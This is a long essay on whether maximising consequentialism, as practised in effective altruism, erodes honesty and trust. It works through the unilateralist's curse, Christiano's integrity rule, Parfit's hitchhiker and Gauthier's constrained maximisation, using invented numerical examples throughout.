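*Considering Considerateness* looks at what happens when someone who steers people belongs to a movement. It defines being considerate as letting how people would like you to treat them guide how you do treat them, for example by being friendly, honest and reliable. The direct benefits are usually small, since friendliness does little more than briefly lift someone's mood, so a maximiser trying to prevent thousands of deaths might decide not to bother being considerate.

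Schubert and Cotton-Barratt argue that this overlooks indirect effects on four things: your reputation within the movement, cooperation among its members, the movement's reputation with outsiders, and trust in society generally. One of their examples is close to the fundraiser's case. Showing donors only the positive evidence about a charity might raise more money. But a donor who later finds the negative evidence may come to doubt the fundraiser's whole movement, and colleagues who see her get away with it may copy her.

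EA has an extra reason to be careful, because work by Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett has shown that many people already think of consequentialists as callous and willing to break rules. People may see an EA member's lapse as the natural result of EA's ideas, whereas in another movement they would see it as one person's bad behaviour. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that EA members should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires, for instance by clearly stating the important arguments against their own views as well as avoiding falsehoods.

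The essay concedes that considerateness takes time and attention, and that being inconsiderate can get things done faster. The benefits of a good reputation also come slowly, so it matters less to people who think the next few years are critical. But zealous people often believe their cause is urgent, so they are the most likely to be tempted by this exception and to misuse it.

Karnofsky worried about what happens when utilitarians in EA disagree on whether honesty does the most good. If 80% of them thought utilitarianism supports honesty and integrity and 20% thought it doesn't, he expected the community to have noticeably low integrity. He thought the 20% might also change what was sensible for the other 80%, because integrity works better where it is common.

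Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking a colleague's word saves you a day of checking if the colleague is honest and loses you four days if not. If 5% of colleagues are willing to deceive you, taking their word saves three-quarters of a day on average. At 20%, the average gain is zero, and you might as well check everything. Honest colleagues then face the same checks as everyone else, so they benefit less from being honest. The problem is worse for larger projects, which rely on more people. At the 20% rate, the chance that four colleagues picked at random are all honest is only about 41%.

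The 20% was a thought experiment. Karnofsky believed that EA members tended to have unusually high integrity, though more despite utilitarianism than because of it. Koehler replied that most pressures on members, including a conventional moral upbringing and the wish to get on with other people, push them towards moderation. If that's right, the deceptive minority may stay small enough for members to keep trusting one another.

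Members can also come to distrust each other because they are maximising conflicting goals. Two people who are maximising the same thing have little reason to mislead each other, unless one thinks the other has poor judgement. But EA has two camps that disagree about how many people the future should hold, and each may gain if the other's plans fail.

Karnofsky imagined a movement so divided that most members would be devoted to maximising something you weren't. You would then have to treat whatever they told you as selective, like a report of only the best of 12 grades. Ordinary people have conflicting aims too, but most also care about keeping their word, which gives others something to rely on. Karnofsky noted that, in practice, the two camps within EA seem to try hard to find common ground.

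### One mistaken member is enough

A movement whose members are all honest and share one objective can still do harm if any of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the step is a good idea. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to take it.

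Suppose 20 organisers each consider a misleading recruitment campaign that would discredit the whole movement, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is worthwhile. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one runs the campaign. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 5% each, that chance is 23% for five organisers and 92% for 50.

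Here many people judge a single option, unlike in the optimiser's curse, and the most enthusiastic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

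The 64% figure holds only if the organisers' errors are independent. If all 20 rely on the same adviser and share the adviser's mistakes, the chance of a campaign is only 5%. If they belong to four circles of five, and the members of each circle think alike, it is about 19%. Members of a real movement read many of the same things, so the true figure is probably well below 64%. But when people who think alike make a mistake, they all make it, so none of them will object.

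*Managing risks while trying to do good* suggests one way people could come to share a mistake. Altruists care about status, which they often gain before the results of their work are known. This gives them a motive to hide or play down the risks of their projects, perhaps even from themselves. Colleagues who rely on their accounts will then all underestimate the same risks.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. They might pool their evidence before deciding. They might also require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead, since anyone who finds that nobody else wants to act should suspect their own estimate. In one version of the model, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best policy is to act only if your estimate is above 0.54 when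 two people could act, and above 1 when four could.

People can also let the group decide while continuing to disagree. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) offered the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. Any of these methods could stop the recruitment campaign, but pooling evidence works only if the organisers are frank with one another, so they will have trouble using it if they have got into the habit of steering each other.

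*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that society already discourages people from acting alone, and that many who did so anyway, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, made the world better. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether conformity would have helped historically. Good ideas are also more likely to be acted on when many people can act alone. If each of 20 people has only a 5% chance of recognising that a step is beneficial, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them takes it.

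How much to restrain people depends on what they are considering. The case for restraint is stronger for a deceptive campaign than for unpopular research, because a movement that gives up its reputation for a short-term gain may find it hard to rebuild it.

It also depends on how strong the evidence from other people's refusal is. One commenter on the reply points out that in the model, everyone is aiming at the common good, which doesn't fit Galileo's dispute with the Church. Another notes that a majority opinion means little if everyone got it from the same guru. An organiser whose 19 colleagues have all decided against a campaign should give their judgement great weight if they reached it separately, but little more weight than a single opinion if they were all following one adviser.

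## The reply that a proper maximiser would count these costs

Defenders of maximising can accept that steering people loses trust and still deny that maximising is to blame. If exaggerated letters lose a charity more donations by damaging trust than they bring in, a fundraiser who sends them has miscalculated and isn't maximising donations. On this view, the fault lies with naive consequentialists, who don't count the indirect harms.

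Suppose the exaggerated letter brings in an extra $10,000, but there is a 10% chance that a journalist exposes it and the charity loses $150,000 in future gifts. The expected loss is $15,000, which is more than the gain, so a strict maximiser would send the accurate letter even without a rule against lying.

A careful maximiser also allows for her own tendency to miscount. Suppose she puts the chance of exposure at only 4%, which makes the expected loss $6,000, so the exaggerated letter seems better by $4,000. But she wants the money, and if fundraisers in her position usually guess half the true chance, she should use 8%. The expected loss is then $12,000, and the accurate letter is better by $2,000. She is still maximising when she makes this correction, just as an expert archer who aims to one side to allow for the wind is still trying to hit the target.

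Chappell (2014), in *Objections to Consequentialism*, uses similar reasoning to explain away the standard counterexamples, such as the doctor who kills a patient for her organs. The killing strikes us as reckless, and stipulating that it is for the best doesn't remove that reaction. Chappell thinks it is much harder than most people realise to find a real case where an act maximises the value one could rationally expect and still seems repugnant on reflection.

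The archery comparison overstates how well a maximiser can learn to correct for bias. An archer sees where each arrow lands and learns how much to allow for the wind, but a fundraiser rarely finds out why a donor stopped giving. Allowing for bias also protects trust only when the expected gain from dishonesty is modest. If the exaggerated letter brought in an extra $1 million, the gain would outweigh the harm even if exposure were certain. A defender can answer that an estimate that large is probably wrong, for the same reasons that the top-scoring option usually turns out worse than estimated. That is often true, but it makes the fundraiser's honesty depend on how sceptical she is about her own best ideas.

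### A standard is not a method

A theory that ranks acts by their outcomes can be a standard of rightness without being a method of deciding. This is the usual answer to the worry that it is odd to keep such a theory if calculating so often goes wrong. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives the example of someone holding a gun with a misaligned sight. The standard is to hit the target, but the best method may be to aim two feet to the right. Similarly, utilitarianism can imply that it is wrong to decide by working out what would maximise wellbeing, whenever deciding that way would lower it.

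R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. In daily life people follow simple principles that generally work well, and in calmer moments they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" has whatever motives lead to the best results, even if those motives rarely involve thinking about results. In *Act utilitarianism*, a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) calls both kinds of view indirect utilitarianism.

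This debate has given the word "naive" a second meaning. *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, an EA Forum reference page, applies it both to people who overlook indirect consequences and to the view that a consequentialist should always be motivated by the consequentialist standard. A group organiser who calculates the value of every conversation, including any lost trust, is naive only in the second sense.

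In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) explains what that organiser would still be missing. Suppose a colleague helps you move into a new flat. The boxes get there whether the colleague is a friend or is trying to win your favour. But a friend would also have helped when it was inconvenient or when you were in a bad mood, so a friend gives you something to rely on as well as an afternoon's work. Pettit argues that love, honesty and respect are also goods that depend on what a person would have done in other circumstances, not only on what the person did.

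Someone who helps you only after checking that helping promotes the general good hasn't given you friendship, even if you never find out. The Victorian jurist John Austin, whom Pettit quotes, said that no sound utilitarian ever wanted a lover to "kiss his mistress with an eye to a common weal".

Pettit's account, on which calculating among friends has a cost even if nobody notices, strengthens this defence. In the earlier examples, a maximiser lost trust only if somebody noticed or suspected the steering. But the argument works only for a maximiser whose objective includes friendship, so a fundraiser who counts only donations has no reason to take this cost into account.

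Askell thinks direct calculation may still suit large decisions, such as which charities to fund, what career to follow, or how to advise others on these choices. People can make these decisions slowly, the stakes justify the effort, and calculating is unlikely to alienate friends or conflict with norms such as honesty. The advice example seems doubtful, because students have reason to discount career advice from organisers whose funding depends on the careers their members choose.

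A commenter on Askell's post warned that utilitarians have an incentive to exaggerate how much their theory agrees with common sense, because agreement makes it more palatable. The commenter's example was that people often claim, with little argument, that utilitarianism justifies strongly favouring one's own children. Which rules of thumb do the most good is a hard empirical question, and the answer might be uncomfortable.

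The two-level view also gives an awkward verdict if the fundraiser follows a rule against misleading donors when the exaggerated letter would have gone unnoticed and paid for more nets. It implies that she decided rightly but acted wrongly. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that it can be problematic to prescribe rules for decisions while giving them no part in what makes acts right. Defenders can reduce the awkwardness by judging acts by the results one could rationally expect, as Pettit does, but it returns whenever the fundraiser has good evidence that this particular lie is safe.

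### Rules for people who cannot do the sum

In *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics*, Kulveit explains why a maximiser should distrust that evidence. The consequences of one act are hard to predict or to check afterwards, but it is easier to learn what usually happens when many people follow or break a rule.

Suppose each misleading letter loses a charity $2,000 on average in the long run, and luck shifts the result of any one letter by about $10,000 in either direction. A fundraiser who sends one learns almost nothing from the result. Over 400 letters, the average result is accurate to within about $500, so the loss is clear. Few fundraisers will send 400 misleading letters, but a profession might, so its rule against them can rest on far more evidence than any member has.

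Kulveit has a different argument for virtues. People leave most of their important decisions to their future selves, so much of an act's effect is to change who will make those decisions. A fundraiser who exaggerates once may raise a little more money but become someone who exaggerates easily. Shaping a future self is a bit like choosing a mechanic for a car that makes strange noises. A reckless mechanic who is only asked to stop the noise may remove the part of the brake that causes it. The customer can't specify the repair, so it's better to look for a good mechanic.

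The post compares this with physics. Quantum mechanics is a deeper theory than Newton's, but anyone aiming artillery with a pocket calculator should use Newton's, because working from the quantum level would fail horribly. In this comparison, consequentialism is the deeper theory, but it implies that beings like us should mostly use something simpler. So when a clever calculation favours breaking a clearly sensible rule such as "don't lie", Kulveit takes this as a sign that the person calculating is probably "more confused and less smart" than they think.

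The rules are only as good as the process that produced them, and a rule may survive because it suits powerful people. One commenter defended virtues as habits that had proved beneficial over time, and another asked whether slavery had spread by the same process. A third thought a real utilitarian has a non-trivial chance of someday having to do something seriously at odds with conventional morality. Kulveit replied that the rules needn't be the conventional ones, and gave the example of a personal commitment not to say things that would predictably damage anyone's ability to think clearly, even when saying them would do some good.

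Kulveit also dislikes the word "naive", because it suggests that anyone smart who has spent a few hours on a question can't be naive about it. Kulveit prefers to say that all consequentialism run on human brains is "bounded", and reports being most prone to these mistakes when consequentialism seemed most obviously to be the only sensible theory. This is a serious difficulty for the defence of maximising, which divides people into those who calculate well and those who calculate badly, because most people who calculate badly believe they calculate well.

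### Choosing as if everyone knew

Rules of thumb don't help when it's unclear whether they apply. Christiano offers a method that a consequentialist can use in any situation. He picks the action whose consequences he likes best, but he imagines that choosing an action reveals to everyone that he is someone who would choose it.

Suppose a friend has told you a secret. Having the friend's confidence is worth 10 units to you, and passing the secret on would be worth 3. If there is a 10% chance that the friend finds out and stops confiding in you, the ordinary expected loss is 1, so you tell. Under Christiano's rule, you count the full 10 and keep the secret, because a friend who had known you would tell wouldn't have confided in you.

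This is strange, since the friend has already told you and nothing you do now can change that. Christiano deliberately decides as if he didn't yet know whether the friend would confide in him. *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013) describes an earlier version of the idea, called T-consequentialism, which recommends whichever action would have the best consequences *if the theory recommended it*. If it recommended betraying confidences, friends wouldn't confide in its followers, so it recommends keeping confidences.

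Pretending that your choice reveals itself to everyone is a shortcut for weighing several real influences on what people expect of you. These are their past dealings with you, their experience of similar people, your reputation, their abstract reasoning about what you would do, and their attempts to read your character from your face and manner. Christiano reasons that these influences must add up to 100%. If each gives you some reason to act with integrity, the pretence should lead to about the same decisions as weighing them all separately.

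Whether each of them gives you a reason depends on which decision theory, or account of rational choice, you accept. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects. Christiano instead uses updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that would have looked best before you learned the facts of the case. It therefore takes into account that the friend predicted your choice correctly and that people who reason like you will probably choose as you do, even though your act causes neither.

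This difference can change whether you should pass on the secret. Suppose passing it on is worth 7, the friend's trust is worth 10, and your act can causally affect 60% of what that trust depends on. A causal reasoner counts a loss of 6 and tells, while Christiano counts a loss of 10 and doesn't. So the reply that a proper maximiser would always count lost trust relies partly on a disputed theory of choice.

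Christiano doesn't apply the pretence mechanically. If he and a partner had to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't assume that picking 17 made the partner pick it too. He also wouldn't bomb Moscow after an invasion of Latvia on the theory that being that vindictive guarantees no invasion ever happens.

### When the chance of detection is small

Christiano thinks integrity mostly matters just as much when betrayal is harder to spot, because people react more strongly to betrayals they were unlikely to notice. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of noticing Bob's bad behaviour, and if she does, she withdraws cooperation worth $1,000 to him. Bob's expected loss is $500. If she has only a 5% chance of noticing but reacts ten times as strongly, his expected loss is still $500 (5% of $10,000).

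Alice might react ten times as strongly because deterring Bob requires it. She also has only about a tenth as much evidence about how people behave when she is unlikely to catch them, so each case she catches should influence her nearly ten times as much. Each betrayal she catches stands for about two that took place if she detects 50% of them, and about 20 if she detects 5%.

The compensation can't continue all the way to zero, because Alice, like the charmed donor, can't withdraw more than she was going to give. Christiano accepts that a case where nobody could find out is different, but thinks real situations seldom come close to it. In such a case, the act would have to be unobservable, and the people affected would have to know nothing about how you think and be unable to tell in advance what you would do.

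A commenter doubted that people react this way. Alice usually can't tell how likely Bob thought he was to escape notice, and people's anger at deceit doesn't follow a formula for deterrence. The commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that people forgive a first offence if the offender apologises and makes amends, but don't forgive a series of offences. Christiano based his tenfold figure on reasoning about what Alice should do, without data on what people actually do. If people react only twice as strongly when the chance of being caught is 5%, Bob's expected loss falls from $500 to $100.

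Christiano would happily keep full integrity even if slightly less would be best for him, as long as full integrity would be best for other people. He considers that small sacrifice one of the most efficient ways to help those around him. Full integrity is also much simpler than working out when he could get away with less.

### What the rule permits, and where it leaks

The rule allows some lies. If someone asks Christiano a question and refusing to answer would give away a secret, he will probably lie. A commenter suggested that he could instead refuse to answer some harmless questions too, so that a refusal reveals nothing. He also weighs his promises against other considerations, though he usually gives them a lot of weight. He notes that the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He adds that someone bound only by the literal content of their word is not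 much more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples.

In other ways the rule requires more than honesty. Christiano aims to be someone people will predictably be glad to have dealt with, so he will do favours that bring him no direct benefit. He will say something mean behind a person's back only if that person would be fine with knowing that he says such things. In 2016 he was also willing to retaliate, without direct benefit to himself, against people who wronged him because they expected no consequences.

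One critic in the comments objected that people trust those who follow ordinary standards of integrity, so adopting a standard of one's own could backfire. For example, we tell friends we'll be there for them whatever happens, and a friend who added "unless it costs more than five years of healthy life" would seem odd and less trustworthy. Christiano answered that the unqualified promise is already straightforward if you mean what your friend will take you to mean. The critic also said that an ideal utilitarian needs no concept of integrity. Christiano replied that this view is self-defeating, because such a person shouldn't try to persuade anyone else of it and should stop being an ideal utilitarian as soon as possible.

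Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* raises a more troubling case. Suppose you are thinking of hiding Anne Frank's family in your attic. Your Nazi neighbours would be appalled to learn that you are the kind of person who hides Jews, and under the rule, their reaction seems to count as a cost of hiding the family. Christiano had replied that you need only imagine the neighbours learning that you would act subversively *if* you were a dissident, not that you are one. But Hoffman points out that the Nazis would punish someone for that too, because conformist groups treat having any principles of one's own as a threat.

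Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should matter practically but not morally, and that the rule has no principled way to exclude it. The rule may need to distinguish dealings where you are trying to inform people from those where you are rightly trying to keep things from them. Hoffman doubts that anyone can work out from scratch each time which kind of dealing they are in, and describes having principles as a way to avoid that calculation.

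The same essay argues that integrity has an internal side that the rule leaves out. People running late tend to give an arrival time that is too early, which Christiano had explained as a way to look good without consciously lying. If you say you will be five minutes late and arrive ten minutes late, your friend blames you for five minutes and puts the other five down to bad luck, instead of blaming you for all ten. Hoffman largely got over the habit by separating "how do I get there on time?" from "when will I get there?", and now often arrives before the revised time. A maximiser who can't keep wishes and forecasts apart will underestimate lost trust just as people underestimate lateness, and then no rule for weighing that loss will help.

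Six years after the post, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed it but was less sure about everything in the area. He thought his attempts to force other moral intuitions into a consequentialist justification had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error. He had largely given up retaliation, except against people who had agreed to it in advance, for instance in a contract. He found some of the decision-theoretic arguments stronger than before, and he still tried simply to behave with integrity.

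### When nobody has miscalculated

A group can do badly even when every member calculates correctly, which this defence overlooks by attributing bad outcomes to bad calculation. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, describes Henry, a graduate who asks an organisation called Doing the Best We Can how to make the world better. It tells him that political reform would do enormous good but needs many people, so he would do better to earn money and donate it. Henry agrees, but later realises that his most capable peers have had the same advice, so reform was unlikely largely because people like them had concluded that it was.

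Suppose there are 1,000 such graduates, each of whom can do 1 unit of good by donating. If *n* of them campaign instead, those *n* achieve a total of 0.005 × *n*² units. A lone campaigner achieves 0.005 units, so Henry should donate if everyone else does, and together they achieve 1,000 units. If everyone else campaigns, Henry adds about 10 units by joining them, so he should campaign too, and together they achieve 5,000 units. Henry should campaign if he expects at least 100 others to, and otherwise he should donate.

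In both outcomes, every graduate does the best available act given what the others do. Hayward concludes that the problem lies in the utilitarian standard for individual acts, so calling other principles mere rules of thumb doesn't solve it. A defender can reply that Henry has overlooked some options, such as collecting pledges to campaign if 100 others will. This would probably work for people who can find and believe one another, but the need for such pledges shows how much even a perfect calculator depends on what the others are expected to do.

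Honesty, like campaigning, can do the most good when others practise it too. Karnofsky therefore feared that if 20% of EA were deceitful, this might change the right choice for everyone else. In an appendix to his 2022 post, he considered the reply that a proper maximiser would avoid such harms. On this view, if a low-trust movement is bad for the right objective, maximising correctly would prevent it, and if it isn't, perhaps such a movement isn't bad.

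Karnofsky answered that he values honesty partly for its own sake, and would have trouble accepting a conclusion against it even if the reasoning seemed good. He added that promoting a goal widely can harm it, as when the careful fundraiser trains ten thousand less careful recruits. EA is a set of messages meant for many people, so it should be judged by what its typical and worst listeners will do with them.

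Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, questions whether the fact that people would misuse a theory counts against it. Misuse doesn't seem to bear on whether a theory is true, since a correct theory can still be dangerous to advertise. This doesn't address Karnofsky's practical worry, however. One reply is that anyone sophisticated enough to follow these debates can see that utilitarianism doesn't justify reckless or criminal acts. But Kulveit's experience suggests that sophistication offers little protection, and a growing movement can't limit its audience to sophisticated people.

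### A defence that can absorb anything

Calling an argument "naive" can also end a discussion that ought to continue. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* criticises the reasoning that people always find excuses to break moral rules, so they should dismiss any argument for breaking one. People also have biases against breaking rules. Someone who is proud of their integrity and has nothing to gain personally from a lie may be far more biased against telling it than in favour.

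The post's example is a person who fears that AI will cause human extinction. They could perhaps slow AI down by writing articles about its water and electricity use, which doesn't worry them. The person may well be biased against writing these articles. But if readers knew that the writer published arguments without believing them, they would discount everything else by the same writer, including the warnings about extinction. Christiano's rule therefore counts heavily against the articles because of this loss of trust, and applying it doesn't require calling anyone naive.

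A related complaint is that defenders of maximising can absorb any criticism by replying "maximise correctly". Critics of EA call this "EA judo". Someone points out a harm, and the defender replies that avoiding it would do more good, so the critic is helping EA to improve. On Twitter, one critic said that the optimal amount of optimal charity is not 100%, and an EA member replied that good EAs take this into account. The critic said that bad ones get caught in a misery trap, and the member called that a flaw in those people, not in EA. Defenders can absorb even Karnofsky's plea for moderation, since anyone who thinks moderation works better can describe it as maximising over strategies.

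The reply that a proper maximiser would count these costs is fair when the question is whether an objective is worth having, because pursuing an objective badly doesn't show that it's the wrong one. But if people who adopt a principle keep making the same mistakes, saying that they applied it wrongly becomes a weak excuse, because how good a principle is to live by depends partly on whether ordinary people can follow it.

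Vinding (2023), in *A Gödelesque argument against being a pure consequentialist*, uses a similar complaint to give a reason for distrusting pure consequentialists. A pure consequentialist, who gives weight to no other value, can judge every objection only by its consequences, so if the view is consistent, no coherent reasoning from within it could refute it. Other people may reasonably wonder what else such a person can't question. The argument applies to prudent calculators as much as to naive ones, but to few real people. Most consequentialists hold their view with some doubt, and can change their minds because of an argument or a stubborn intuition without first asking whether doing so would have good results.

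"Maximise correctly" gives guidance only if someone says in advance what correct maximising forbids. Christiano's rule does this for the friend's secret by forbidding disclosure even when it looks beneficial. But a person who follows the rule because it leads to the best results has a reason to drop it when it seems not to. A friend who understands this has to wonder how good that person is at spotting exceptions.

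## Becoming someone who will not cross certain lines

Consequentialists could reassure their friends by becoming people who don't look for exceptions to their rules. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an EA Forum post from August 2022, recommends that they do this by deliberately changing their own motives. They would acquire a real aversion to acts such as lying and killing, because other people trust an aversion more than a calculation that happens to come out against those acts.

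### Two surgeons

Suppose you need an operation in a city with a severe shortage of transplant organs, where the death of one healthy young person can save several others. You can choose between two surgeons, both with excellent ratings. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs, because he finds murder abhorrent and almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it either, but only because someone might find out, which would do too much damage to him and to the reputation of consequentialism.

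According to the post, most people would probably choose Andrew. Andrew would have to abandon the whole basis of his morality before killing a patient, while Bob would only have to underestimate the chance of discovery once. Bob might even kill without misjudging anything, if the chance of discovery really was close to zero. Better reasoning therefore wouldn't make Bob safe, which is a problem for the reply that a proper maximiser would take lost trust into account.

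When Bob loses patients to Andrew, he also loses money he could have spent on whatever he thinks good. Suppose he loses $50,000 a year in fees, which he would have given to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Suppose also that once in 20 years he meets a patient he could kill undetected to save five others. If he had an aversion to murder, he would pass up that opportunity, and a net four lives would be lost in 20 years, or 0.2 a year. But he would no longer lose the fees, and donating them would save 10 lives a year. On these invented figures, Bob's own standard implies that he should acquire the aversion if he can. He could remain a consequentialist about everything else.

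The post gives some less violent examples. We trust the word of someone who abhors lying more than that of someone who merely doesn't want a reputation as a liar. We also rely less on friends who calculate before helping, as Pettit's account of friendship implies.

Christiano's rule may already solve the problem, but only for people who won't later find arguments for abandoning the rule. The post therefore suggests that consequentialists could come to value integrity for its own sake, and most of the particular constraints would then follow.

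The argument works only if peers can at least partly read one another's motives, since an aversion that nobody can detect wins no trust. The extra trust must also be worth more than the good acts that the constraint rules out. Finally, the change must be nearly irrevocable, because if Bob could drop his aversion whenever he found a good enough reason, his patients would be relying on his reasoning again.

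The post concludes that some self-modification is probably right for most agents who, like humans, benefit from trust and have motives their peers can partly see, but it doesn't specify how many constraints to adopt. It accepts that a reversible change may sometimes be better because it has fewer downsides, as long as reversing it would take more than a trivial reason. It leaves open which AI systems the argument would apply to. The argument is weaker for people powerful enough to do without others' trust.

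### The traveller nobody will drive home

The idea is much older than EA. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory "indirectly self-defeating" if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them end up achieving those aims less well. He is interested in cases where having a motive does harm even if the person who has it never makes a mistake in acting on it.

Philosophers now call Derek Parfit's best-known example "Parfit's hitchhiker". A man's car breaks down in the desert. He stops the only other driver around and promises her a large reward for taking him home, which he can't pay until they get there. He never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and once he was home, paying would only cost him money. He therefore knows he wouldn't pay, and because he can't lie convincingly, the driver knows it too. She leaves him in the desert for the night. He would have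 been better off as someone who keeps promises even at a loss.

He can't solve the problem by deciding to pay. Parfit points out that you can't decide to do something you know you won't do, and this man knows he won't pay once he gets home.

The traveller in the story is self-interested, but the same thing could happen to an altruist. Suppose she promises the driver $500 but believes the money would do far more good if spent on mosquito nets. Once she is home, she no longer needs the driver, and they will never meet again. By a strict calculation, she should keep the money and buy the nets. A driver who understands this will leave her in the desert too.

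Parfit thinks consequentialism is probably self-defeating in the same indirect way. He calls people "pure do-gooders" if they always try to make outcomes as good as possible. A world of pure do-gooders would probably go worse than one where people had certain other motives. Most happiness comes from loving particular people, working well, and acting on other strong desires that pure do-gooders would seldom act on. Pure do-gooders would also deceive themselves, since someone who wants a person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. Parfit therefore argues that it would be better if people had a strong disposition not to kill, which gave way only when they believed killing would make the outcome very much better.

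Parfit thinks none of this refutes consequentialism, because the theory can recommend motives other than maximising. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist recognises this too. Some of those motives will occasionally lead people to do what the theory counts as wrong.

Parfit's example is Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. Clare is a consequentialist, so she believes she acted wrongly. But she also believes it would be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, because the love does more good than harm. Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing". Bob would be in the same position if he acquired the aversion and one day refused to kill when killing really would have been for the best.

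### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that evolution has already given people motives of this kind. In his theory, emotions hold people to promises and threats they would otherwise abandon. A blog review, *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, describes how guilt can stop someone from cheating when a dispassionate calculation favours it. Emotions also show other people what to expect, because they are hard to fake. If they were easy to fake, people would stop treating them as signals, and faking them would no longer bring any benefit.

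The New York Review of Books illustrated the theory with a shopper who refuses to buy a South African melon during apartheid. Even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that a boycott won't help end apartheid, she still doesn't want the melon. The surgeons' patients are looking for this kind of motive, one that a clever argument doesn't dislodge. Frank thought we should be glad to have such feelings, because calculating, selfish people would consistently do much worse than impulsive, emotional ones.

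The theory also covers some ugly feelings, such as the desire for revenge. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* notes that Frank's book opens with Hatfields massacring McCoys in a famous American family feud. The killings did the murderers no good, but fewer enemies may be willing to provoke a family known to take revenge whatever the consequences.

Frank ran an experiment to test whether strangers can tell who will cooperate. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that the logic of the theory depends on David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", an idea that other philosophers have criticised severely.

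### How well other people must read you

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to show that moral constraints can be rational even for people who care only about their own interests. He compares a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever is best for himself, with a constrained maximiser, who is willing to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit her more, as long as she expects others to keep them too.

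Suppose fundraisers from two charities agree to swap lists of their best donors. Each can send a good list or a useless one. If both send good lists, each raises $2,000 from them. If both send useless ones, each raises $1,000 from her own donors. If only one sends a good list, she raises nothing, because the cheat reaches her donors first and raises $3,000.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other fundraiser does, sending the useless list brings in $1,000 more, yet both do better if both are honest. A straightforward maximiser therefore sends the useless list. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that a constrained maximiser cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, given how likely she thinks the others are to do their part. In this example, she needs to be more than 50% confident that the other fundraiser will be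 honest.

Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, which means that others can read their motives better than chance but not perfectly. The model uses three probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one misreads him, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the share of the population that is constrained.

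In all other meetings, neither side cooperates. A person who exploits another gets a payoff of 1, and the victim gets 0. Each person gets *u″* if both cooperate and *u′* if neither does. In the fundraisers' case, dividing the dollar amounts by 3,000 gives *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3.

A constrained maximiser starts from *u′*, the payoff when nobody cooperates. With probability *rp* she meets and recognises another constrained maximiser, and gains *u″* − *u′*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* a straightforward maximiser exploits her, and she loses *u′*. Her expected payoff is

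*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u′*. He gains 1 − *u′* whenever he exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq*, so his expected payoff is

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Constraint pays if her total is larger than his, which rearranges to

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′* / [*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

For the fundraisers, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. If half of all fundraisers are constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q* for constrained fundraisers to average more than straightforward ones. When *p* is 60% and *q* is 20%, both types average $1,200. If *p* rises to 80%, constrained fundraisers average $1,300 and straightforward ones still average $1,200.

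| Share of fundraisers who are constrained | *p* must be more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 times *q* |
| 50% | 3 times *q* |
| 25% | 5 times *q* |
| 10% | 11 times *q* |

Exploiting someone always yields more than cooperating with them, so the first term on the right of the formula is always greater than 1. Constraint therefore can't be the better choice if cheats fool honest people as often as honest people recognise each other, even in a population where almost everyone is honest. If cheats never fooled anyone, constraint would be the better choice as soon as there was one other honest person to meet and some chance of recognising them.

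The surgeons' case is easier than the fundraisers', because a patient can't exploit a surgeon. Bob would gain from a visible aversion to murder even if no one else in the city had any scruples. The fundraisers risk being exploited every time they cooperate, so they need enough other people to be like them.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen objects that the model treats that number as fixed. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers, who aren't making a choice of their own. If everyone is choosing what sort of person to be, *r* depends on what they all choose. When *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%, a fundraiser does better by being constrained only if more than a third of fundraisers already are. The first to reform in a town below that threshold would be worse off, while in a town above it the remaining fundraisers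 would have a reason to reform too. Hayward's graduates are in a similar position, since they should campaign only if enough others will.

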